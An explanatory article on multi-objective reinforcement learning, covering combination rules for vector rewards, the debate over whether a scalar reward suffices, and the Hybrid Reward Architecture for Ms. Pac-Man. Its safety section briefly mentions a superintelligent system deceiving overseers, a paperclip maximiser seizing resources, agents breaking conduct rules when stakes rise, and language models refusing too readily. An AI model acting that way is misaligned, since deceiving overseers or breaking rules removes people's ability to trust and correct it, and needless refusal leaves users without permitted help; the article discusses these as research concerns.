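# Multi-objective optimisation and reward decomposition: how AI agents trade off conflicting goals

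## Conflicting goals, vector rewards and the rules for combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks where the agent's goals conflict. The controller of a dam, for example, should produce electricity, leave enough water for irrigation and keep the risk of flooding low, but holding water back for the dry season makes a flood more likely. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual engineering approach, which is to give each event a reward or a penalty, add them into one number and train the agent on the total. The alternative is to keep a separate score for each goal and choose a rule for combining the scores. Different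 rules can favour quite different behaviour, and so can the same rule applied at a different point.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent's surroundings are in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The surroundings then change to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. Ordinarily this is a scalar reward, a single number. If it depends only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history, the reward is Markovian. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action some probability. (For a language model, the policy is its set of probabilities for the next token, meaning the next word or piece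 of a word.)

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total reward over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards.

Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns in different runs. Value functions therefore measure the average return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], relates values at neighbouring steps. It states that the value of a state is the expected value, written E, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Most learning algorithms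 adjust their estimates until this equation holds.

When the reward is a single number, any two policies can be ranked by their expected returns from a given starting state, with ties possible. There is also always a best policy that is deterministic and needs no memory of the past. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that neither property is guaranteed when there are several goals.

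### Vector rewards and Pareto dominance

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from a standard one in its reward function, which returns d numbers at each step instead of one. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, write the process as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition probabilities, γ the discount factor, μ the probabilities of the starting states, and R the reward function. Each number R returns is a reward component that scores one goal, and together the components form the vector reward. Returns and value functions also become vectors, with one entry per goal. In reward decomposition, a designer starts from a single reward and splits it into components so that the agent can learn about each separately.

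Vectors do not always have an order. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three deterministic policies, and every run of a policy gives the same return for speed and for safety:

A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4), C = (0, 10)

A is better than B on speed and worse on safety, and the scores don't determine which goal matters more. But a policy scoring (3, 4) would be a poor choice when B is available, because B matches it on safety and beats it on speed. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other available policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, as A, B and C are, and the results of all such policies make up the Pareto front.

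Dominance removes bad options but does not choose among the rest. For that one needs a scalarisation, a rule u that turns the vector into one number. (Much of the literature calls u a utility function.)

### Combination rules

The most common rule is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation:

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

A weighted sum combines the goals using weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1. It suits cases where the goals have something like prices. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices per kilo and the weighted sum is the income. Since a weight sets how much one unit of a goal contributes, the scale of a component acts as a hidden weight. For example, recording speed in metres per hour instead of kilometres per hour multiplies its influence by a thousand.

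To apply the rule to the robot, let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4. At w = 0.5, A and C both score 5, and moving w in either direction raises one of them. The better of A and C therefore always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects B, even though B is Pareto-optimal. On a graph, B lies below the line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the set, which is the boundary of its convex hull.

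Someone could reasonably want B. In the mining example, the owner may prefer a site with a modest amount of two minerals to a site rich in one, because the mixed site partly satisfies two sets of clients. If the mixed site is poor enough, no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable choice. An owner who chooses it anyway is using some non-linear rule, perhaps without having written it down.

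Maximin is one such rule. It scores a policy by its worst goal:

u(V) = min(V₁, …, V_d)

A and C score 0 and B scores 4, so maximin selects B. Maximin is a natural rule when the goals stand for different people and fairness between them matters. However, it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so it needs a tie-break to avoid choosing a dominated policy.

The product rule multiplies the scores, u(V) = V₁ × V₂ × … × V_d. A and C again score 0, and B wins with 16. Changing the units of a score multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking, which is an advantage over the weighted sum. But the rule makes sense only when no score is negative, since two bad scores of −5 would multiply to a good one of 25.

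Lexicographic ordering ranks the goals strictly. It compares policies on the top goal and looks at the next goal only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With speed on top it selects A, and with safety on top it selects C. It never selects B here, and it would give up any amount of safety for the smallest gain in speed. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can imitate this ordering by giving speed more than ten times the weight of safety. (Thresholded rules, which stop counting a goal once it is good enough, soften the strictness.)

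The Chebyshev rule, which appears often in experiments, measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each goal and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The policy's score is the largest result, and lower scores are better. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, A and C score 5 and B scores 3, so B wins.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much this matters for an agent that has to learn. Their agent steered a submarine towards treasures that were worth more the farther away they were, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The task has ten Pareto-optimal results, and the middle ones lie below the line between the extremes, as B does. They trained the agent with 11 weightings and repeated everything ten times. The weighted sum ended with two of the ten results, both extremes, and the Chebyshev rule ended with three. Pareto Q-learning,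 which keeps a set of undominated value vectors instead of reducing them to one number, found nine.

The two low counts probably have different causes. The weighted sum cannot reach the middle results with any weights because of the shape of the front. The Chebyshev rule can in principle reach every Pareto-optimal result with the right weights, so its low count must come from the weights tried or from the learning process. Shah and Jeewa did observe agents finding good solutions during training and then losing them. In a second task, with three goals and a front of unknown shape, the weighted sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule. Pareto Q-learning could not run on that task because it stores a table entry for every state and action, and the table would have been too large.

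### Average returns and single runs

So far each policy has given the same result every time. Suppose the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each run and follows A on heads and C on tails. Its average return is (5, 5), which beats B on both goals. If we judge policies by their average return and allow coin tosses, B is no longer Pareto-optimal. But no single run returns (5, 5), because the robot is either fast and unsafe under A or safe but makes no progress under C.

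Whether the coin toss is better than B depends on when one applies the combination rule u. Applying it to the average return gives u(E[G]), called scalarised expected returns. Applying it to each run's return G and then averaging gives E[u(G)], called expected scalarised returns.

| Rule | A | B | C | Coin toss, rule applied to the average | Coin toss, rule applied to each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
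| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Under maximin and the product rule, the coin toss is the best option by one method and no better than A or C by the other. For the weighted sum, the order of averaging and combining makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) makes the same point about linear rules in general. An engineer who has only used weighted sums may therefore never have had to choose between the two methods.

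Whether to judge a policy by its average result or by each individual result depends on who lives with the results. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a relaxed employer can offset a late day with an early one, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be acceptable by itself. Roijers and colleagues give a clearer example from medicine, in which a policy gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient few side effects but little relief. The average over patients may look excellent, but each patient is treated once and gets a poor trade-off.

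The weighted sum is much more useful when averages are the right measure and random choice is acceptable. Roijers and colleagues show that randomly mixing the policies that some weighting selects, in suitable proportions, can match or beat any other policy on average. The coin toss between A and C, for example, matches or beats B on average. The weighted sum's inability to select B is therefore a problem mainly when the result of each run matters or random choice is unacceptable.

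If the same choice comes up many times within one run, the agent can alternate between actions instead of choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third on both goals if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With a smaller γ, the goal rewarded second loses too much to discounting.

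When a non-linear rule scores each run, the run's score may not equal the sum of its steps' scores. Suppose a run has two steps with rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10). Maximin scores each step 0 but scores the run's total of (10, 10) as 10. The Bellman equation depends on returns being sums, so standard algorithms no longer apply directly, and the best action can depend on what the agent has already received. Vamplew and Foale give a small example in which the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses between an action worth (4, 0) and one worth (0, 4). Under maximin, it should choose the action that rewards whichever goal it is missing, for a score of 4 every time. A policy that uses only the current state picks the wrong action half the time and averages 2.

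The usual remedy is to add the rewards received so far to the agent's description of the state. Vamplew and Foale point out that such an agent must keep receiving rewards after training ends, which earlier work had missed. This is not a problem in a video game, but it may be a serious one for a robot whose rewards came from laboratory sensors that it will not have in the field. A learned model that predicts rewards can only partly replace the sensors. In the example, the model would predict the average of the first reward, (2, 2), and the agent would again have to guess. If a safe alternative worth (3, 3) were available at the start, an agent that can see its rewards should decline it, while an agent that cannot should take it. Vamplew and Foale conclude that designers who expect to lose the true rewards should train with the predicted ones from the beginning.

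A rule can also apply earlier, to the vector reward at each step, with the results then summed over the run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of car collisions, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one crash. The paper compares all three placements of the rule in a simulated workplace, where three workers of differing skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxin. Each worker's dose was a separate reward component, and the rule gave each worker a score that dropped steeply once the dose passed a limit.

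- Applied to each month's total, the rule led to a rotation that held all three workers near the monthly limit, though they sometimes exceeded the daily one.
- Applied to the average over many months, it led to a schedule that protected the two more skilled workers and left the heavy exposure to the least skilled.
- Applied to each day, it led to a schedule that mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills.

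The experiment is only an illustration. It used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each placement, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. But the direction is plausible, and the second schedule illustrates that a non-linear rule does not guarantee fairness. When the limits are too tight for everyone to stay below them, an S-shaped score can favour giving up on one person entirely. Mertens and colleagues also argue that a responsible employer would care about daily, monthly and long-term exposure at once, and that existing methods handle only one at a time.

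### Fixing the trade-off before training or choosing it afterwards

All of this assumes that somebody knows which rule and weights they want. If so, the agent can learn a single policy for that trade-off. Otherwise, it can learn a set of policies with different trade-offs, and somebody can choose one later. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of multi-objective agents, divides the field into these single-policy and multi-policy methods.

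In practice, people often fix the trade-off in advance without really knowing it. Hayes and colleagues describe a designer who picks rewards and penalties, trains the agent, then adjusts the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this semi-blind because the designer sees only the trade-offs that happened to come up. Doubling the reward for electricity may not double the amount produced. They cite a study of an agent controlling a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. It got acceptable results with one hand-made reward, but a later study found better policies by trying several combination rules. Hayes and colleagues also object that the method leaves engineers to decide matters that belong to someone else, such as how much flood risk a town should bear.

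Learning a set of policies first avoids some of this. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that must balance travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every day may be too slow. A planner could instead compute, once, a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and look up the right one each day. In other cases nobody can state the weights, for example when a new railway line would spoil a view. A committee can then choose from the available results, which tends to be easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

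However, finding a set of policies takes a lot of computation. The simplest method is to train one agent per weighting. Shah and Jeewa needed 11 weightings for two goals and 64 for three, and many of these led to the same policy or to nothing useful. The number of undominated policies also typically grows exponentially with the number of goals.

Training one policy that takes the weights as an input requires less compute. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, do this at Ericsson for simulated mobile networks, where data speed, reliability and energy use compete. Their controller makes decisions in less than a millisecond, and a slower program adjusts its weights every few hundred milliseconds or seconds as conditions and the operator's wishes change, without retraining. The method assumes that preferences are a weighted sum, so no setting of the weights would give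 an operator something like B.

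## The dispute over whether one reward number is enough

A weighted sum can leave out policies that someone might reasonably want. Researchers dispute how much this matters for AI in general. The dispute began with *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that all intelligent abilities arise because they help an agent maximise a single reward. The paper argues that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for almost any goal. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. The four authors, all at DeepMind, also cite the company's program AlphaZero, which received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 until then. With this reward, it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

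On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters for intelligence. Even an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects may have to learn about tides, drive vehicles or found a company.

*Reward is enough* uses "reward" to mean a scalar reward, and it deals with conflicting goals in two short passages. In one, it says that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different attitudes to risk. In the other, it lists multi-objective learning among the specialised versions of the problem and argues that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had put his view more bluntly after a talk in 2015, when he said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

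The main reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), came from twelve researchers, many of them specialists in multi-objective methods. They agree that a scalar reward suffices for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for agents to develop some form of language. But they argue that it does not suffice for the human use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. This distinction is not very convincing, because an agent that maximises its long-run reward also has a reason to keep the trust of people whose help it will need.

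They also accept that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with many separate drives, and that an agent with a scalar reward might likewise develop its own internal rewards. They think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical, but they grant that this does not refute a theoretical hypothesis. So the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest on whether a scalar reward could produce intelligence, and they differ more on whether it can represent the goals people actually have. That second disagreement is about Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

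### What one number can express

Vamplew and colleagues first object that no weighted sum selects a policy like B in the robot example, even though B is Pareto-optimal. Silver and colleagues could answer that a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate (2024) rule out much of this answer in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They considered rules that rank policies by several expected returns. Keeping the states, transitions and discount factor unchanged, they proved that a Markovian scalar reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes maximin and lexicographic ordering, except in degenerate cases such as when only one goal makes any difference.

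The theorem sets a demanding test, however. If a designer only needs one particular deterministic policy, B, to come out best, there is always a Markovian reward that achieves this. For example, the designer could give the agent a reward of 1 whenever its action matches B's and 0 otherwise. But the designer must then know B in advance, and Silver and colleagues say that their hypothesis is meant to be much stronger than this. Skalse and Abate prefer the full ranking because agents seldom reach the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. That is a good reason to require more than the right best policy, though an engineer might be content with a reward that gets most of the ranking right.

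The reply's other argument about expression is that lexicographic preferences have no scalar form at all. To see when this is so, it helps to know a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They proved that the expected value of a single number can represent someone's preferences over gambles if and only if the preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
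- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an "infinitely bad" outcome, meaning that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Such an outcome violates the continuity condition. Suppose a prompt delivery is better than a late one, and a late one is better than a fatal accident. Continuity requires some probability of an accident at which a prompt, risky trip is exactly as good as a late, safe one. A finite penalty always implies such a probability. If promptness is worth 1 and an accident carries a penalty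 of 1,000,000, the agent will accept any risk below about one in a million. No scalar can represent the preference of someone who accepts no risk at all. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that meet the other three conditions always have a lexicographic form, and Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequential decisions.

Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right as a point of logic, but it is less clear how many people have such preferences. Anyone who drives to a shop for convenience accepts a small chance of a fatal crash. An agent that strictly put safety first would consider other goals only when its options had exactly the same probability of an accident, and probabilities estimated from data are hardly ever equal. In practice a designer would have to treat small differences in risk as ties, which makes the ordering less strict.

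### Rewards that depend on the past

The scalar side has a better answer than the weighted sum. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over whole histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done. If these meet the four conditions, every history h has a utility u(h), and the designer can reward each step with the change in utility:

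r = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. In the earlier maximin example, with rewards of (10, 0) and then (0, 10), the agent receives 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, for a total of 10, which is the score of the whole run. The same method works for any rule that scores individual runs, including the ones that select B, so a non-linear rule does not by itself require a vector reward.

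It does require memory, because the reward now depends on the past. For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Roughly, putting the same step before two possible futures may change the difference between them only by shrinking it by a discount factor. Even quite simple goals can break this condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, who included Singh and Precup from the *Reward is enough* team, had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no Markovian reward. One example has two states and two actions, and the agent may take either action in the first state as long as it takes the other one in the second. If a Markovian reward made both of these policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state, so the forbidden policies, which repeat the same action, would be optimal too.

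In their post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object to history-dependent rewards. They consider a rule that maximises one goal once another has reached a threshold. Because that other goal can later fall back below the threshold, they argue that the agent must receive 0 until the end of the run, which makes learning slow. This seems partly avoidable, because a designer could reward the agent for each change in utility as it happens and subtract that reward if the total drops. But in the maximin example, the agent would still receive no reward for the first step.

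Their objection about the agent's state is harder to answer. An agent that must track its past rewards already has the information in the vector reward, so it would be odd to let it learn only from the blended number.

A reward of this kind can also score only individual runs, not averages over runs. Maximin applied to average returns ranks the coin toss between A and C above B, and B above both A and C. No scalar utility can produce this ranking, because it values the toss at the average of its values for A and C, which cannot exceed its value for B if both are lower. Bowling and colleagues find a similar conflict in constrained problems, where the agent maximises one goal while keeping the average of another above a limit. These problems can violate both independence and continuity, so the paper concludes that they do not always fit its definition of a goal, although a regulator who caps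 a factory's average emissions would probably consider the cap part of a goal.

Completeness is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it requires that somebody can compare every pair of outcomes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable at all. Someone who is indifferent between two outcomes has judged them equally good, whereas someone who finds them incomparable has no judgement to encode. Abel, who also co-wrote the paper with Bowling, and his co-authors ask researchers to notice what they rule out by using a scalar reward, but do not conclude that they should give it up.

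Even when a complete preference exists, the theorem takes it as given, so someone still has to specify it. Vamplew and colleagues, like Hayes and colleagues, worry that this job falls to engineers. The engineers who build a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. A vector reward leaves the trade-off open so that someone else can settle it later.

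### Changing priorities

The same car illustrates the argument from flexibility. Suppose it has learned from a scalar reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use, and then the price of fuel rises sharply. Someone must redefine the reward and retrain the car. If the car had instead learned about each component separately, and learned policies for many weightings in advance, it could switch to a suitable policy at once.

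This is probably the best argument in the reply, since it holds even if a scalar can express every fixed preference. But the car can adapt only to changes among the components it already has. If a city began to penalise noise and the car had no component for noise, it would have to learn about it from scratch. A scalar agent, meanwhile, may not have to start from nothing when its reward changes. In the forum post, Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent with a learned model of its surroundings could keep the model, though it would still need considerable experience of the new reward. They also admit that multi-objective methods need more computation and that researchers have spent less time refining them.

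Whether scalar or vector reward is the general case depends on the same point. Vamplew and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that a scalar is just a vector with one entry, which makes it the special case. This is true, but one can equally say that an agent with a vector of values V and a fixed rule S is pursuing the single objective S(V). As long as S stays fixed and scores individual runs, a scalar reward with enough memory can express the same task. However, the scalar discards the record of how much each goal contributed, which matters to anyone who wants to inspect the agent's reasons or change S.

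It is also unclear whether scalar or non-scalar rewards are easier to specify. Vamplew and colleagues expect separate rewards to be easier to specify than one number that captures everything. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also argues against scalar rewards, but says that non-scalar rewards are complex to design.

### Safety

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar maximisation is dangerous even if it does produce intelligence. They were struck by how closely the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all resources. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's growing range of abilities as a good thing and do not discuss the risk. One commenter on the forum post also found them uninterested in the internal structure of real reward signals,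 a strange omission if reward explains everything.

But the danger in both stories comes from what the reward leaves out and from maximising the rest without limit. A vector reward that tracked pebbles and energy use would also leave out human welfare, and a scalar reward could include a penalty for harm. Another commenter asked, in effect, what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into channels.

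One argument for keeping rewards separate is that people can check them. An agent with separate rewards can report that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone, whereas an agent with a single reward can report only that left had the higher value. Keeping rewards separate may also help an agent recognise a trade-off it has never met. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it should call a person or shut down if there is time. These advantages for oversight depend on the agent reporting honestly, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

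Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, make the worry about fixed weights more exact. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. A logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve, converts a weighted sum of the two goals into the probability of each choice. If the task scores 2 and the rule scores 5, for example, such an agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If higher stakes raise the task's score to 10, it breaks the rule more than 99% of the time, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it. Capping the task's score would prevent this, but the agent would then also ignore high stakes where people want them to count.

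Brennan and colleagues propose that the agent should learn the trade-off from how often people reward each action in each situation. In their model, an agent's copies all face the same situation, and only those that take the rewarded action are copied again. If people reward the task 80% of the time, a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time people reward the rule. A population that splits 80 to 20 grows fastest. This result depends on the same judgement applying to every copy. If people judged each copy separately, always choosing the task would be best.

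Their results only partly favour keeping goals apart. An agent that weighs both goals but always takes the higher-scoring action also dies out wherever people sometimes reward the other action. Later training that rewards only the task can undo learned restraint, and a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one teaches restraint.

### The argument over language models

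Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns to give each response a single score. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such training tends to favour whichever of the goals combined in that score is easiest to improve.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, restate the case against adding values into a single reward score for language models. They use the term "scalar fallacy" for the assumption that values can be added together and can compensate for one another. Under that assumption, a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious violation. For instance, when a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability, a model trained on one blended score may refuse too readily or comply unsafely. The score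 does not show whether the model noticed the conflict or asked if the person had authorisation. Bao and colleagues want separate scores, with strict priority for hard constraints, but they do not reject RLHF for ordinary requests.

They also ran a pilot test of 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups of people or missing information. Four models gave 364 responses, of which 13.7% handled the difficulty well by the test's criteria and another 13.5% handled it partly well. The models clearly did badly, but the pilot did not compare them with models trained on separate rewards, so it cannot show that scalar rewards caused the failures. Some probably had other causes. For example, one model gave a precise date when the answer depended on a definition the prompt had left open, and splitting the reward by goal would not obviously have helped.

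## A value function for each source of reward: Ms. Pac-Man

Separate rewards can help even when everyone agrees on the goal. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the goal is a high score, which the player earns by steering a character through a maze to eat pellets and fruit while avoiding four ghosts. It was one of the harder games in the Atari set, a collection of old console games used to test learning agents. By 2017 the best published program had scored 6,673 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) reached 25,304 with an agent that learned about each source of points separately.

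The team, at Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory in Montreal, attributed the difficulty to the value function. To predict the total score still to come, an agent must account for more than 150 objects and their positions, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible states. The value of a single pellet depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, which give roughly a thousand states.

### How the Hybrid Reward Architecture works

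The method has four steps:

1. Split the reward into components that add up to the original, R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. In Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own component.
2. For each component, keep only the inputs that affect it. The component for one pellet can ignore all the other pellets.
3. Learn a separate value function Qₖ for each component. These can be separate tables or separate outputs of one neural network, known as heads.
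4. In each state, add up the heads' values for each action and take the action with the highest sum.

(Designers can also split a reward by time horizon instead of by source, or give each of an agent's bodily needs its own module.)

For the third step, the basic version uses Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values. After each move, it shifts Qₖ(s, a) a little towards a target:

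rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

The target is the component's reward for the move plus the discounted value of the next action a′ that is best for that component. Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, so all the heads can learn from the same moves.

The team first tried this on a small task, in which an agent collects five fruits from a 10 × 10 grid as fast as it can. The fruits appear at random in five of ten possible places, and each is worth 1. The team compared the new method with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns one value for the total reward. Both used the same neural network, but DQN trained it on the summed output, while the new method trained each of ten heads on its own fruit. The new method did clearly better. When the team removed the irrelevant inputs from each head, it improved further, while DQN with the same reduced network got worse. This is the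 paper's clearest evidence that the decomposition itself helps, because so little else differed between the two methods.

The heads did best with a different target, however, which replaces the maximum with an average:

rₖ + γ × (the average of Qₖ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

This target gives the value of taking one action and then moving at random for ever. These values can still guide an agent to the fruit. They rise towards it because a random walker tends to reach a nearby fruit sooner than a distant one. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also used random-walk values.

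### The scores, and what the designers supplied

The team tested Ms. Pac-Man with two kinds of start. The fixed start always begins the game in the same state, while the random start begins it at some point in a recorded human game, which makes a memorised route much less useful.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
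| Best earlier program (a different one for each test) | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, from object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

The team trained A3C, a standard deep-learning agent of the time, on 800 million frames of the game and their own agent on about 150 million.

The agent also had a lot of help from its designers. They gave it the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels, although A3C gained little from the same information. More importantly, they decided how much risk a reward justified by choosing a weight for each type of object. The agent learned close to 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places in the four mazes, and it valued an object by multiplying the value for the object's location by the object's weight. The weights were 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet (which makes the ghosts edible for a while), 200 for a fruit, 1,000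 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. The game itself gives between 100 and 5,000 points for a fruit and deducts none for touching a ghost.

Simply adding up the heads' values still did not work well enough. At first the agent repeated the same bad route, so the team added a head that gave random values for the first 50 steps. Scores then rose to about 10,000 before starting to fall. As the agent learned more, the ghost heads came to dominate the sum. When only a few pellets remained, their small values could not outweigh the danger, so the agent kept away from the ghosts and failed to finish levels. The team therefore rescaled the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1, whatever was left on the board, and changed the ghost weight to −10. The last few pellets could then count as much as a full maze. This was a sensible fix, but it meant that the winning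 agent did not act on a fixed weighted sum. After watching the agent fail, the designers had made the balance between points and safety shift as the board emptied.

In a further experiment, the agent scored 999,990, the most the game's counter can show. Van Seijen and colleagues had added a head that memorised every sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and then replayed those sequences. This works because the game's randomness is the same every time, and they present it as a way of exploiting the fixed-start test.

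Later results suggest that splitting the reward doesn't always help. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided the rewards of six Atari games by type and trained agents from images. Their method, which learned how the returns from different sources vary together, matched or beat the Hybrid Reward Architecture on all six games, including Ms. Pac-Man. But on several of them it did no better than a similar method that used the undivided reward. One likely reason is that its heads all worked from the whole screen, so the split did not make any component's problem smaller.

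### Why an agent can wait for ever

The basic version is flawed because the maximum in its target means that each head's value is calculated as if every later action will be chosen for that head's reward alone. If there is one pellet to the left and another to the right, both have high values because the agent could go to either one next. The sum counts both values in full, although the agent can reach only one of the pellets first.

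Suppose the agent stands where three short corridors meet, with a reward of 1 at the end of each, one step away. It can enter a corridor or wait. If it enters the first corridor, it collects 1 at once. It is then two steps from each of the other rewards, so each of their heads reports γ², and the total is 1 + 2γ². If it waits, all three rewards are still one step away when it next moves. Each head reports γ, and the total is 3γ. (Longer corridors multiply both totals by the same factor.)

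The difference between the two totals is

1 + 2γ² − 3γ = (1 − γ)(1 − 2γ)

which is negative whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1. The agent then prefers to wait. Waiting leaves it in the same place with the same values, so it waits again, for ever. An agent that really visited the corridors one after another would collect rewards after 0, 2 and 4 steps of delay, or one step later each if it waited first. With γ = 0.9, the figures are:

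| First action | Sum of the heads | Value the agent can really achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a corridor | 1 + 2γ² = 2.62 | 1 + γ² + γ⁴ = 2.47 |
| Wait one step | 3γ = 2.70 | γ + γ³ + γ⁵ = 2.22 |

The heads overestimate both actions, but they overestimate waiting far more, because the junction is where they disagree most about what to do next.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, analyses this problem. It calls a state like the junction an attractor. In its example, an agent walks into a wall indefinitely while three fruits lie nearby. The paper compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that starves because it cannot choose between food and drink. Breaking ties at random would save the donkey, whose options are equally good, but not the agent at the junction, which gives waiting a strictly higher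 score than its other options.

Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors in tasks where working on one goal never sets another back by more than one turn, as in some scheduling problems. Navigation does not meet this condition, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another. For tasks with predictable, reversible moves and no negative rewards, they prove that a discount factor γ of at most 1/(n − 1) rules out attractors, where n is the number of actions. With four directions, this limit is 1/3, which makes the agent very short-sighted.

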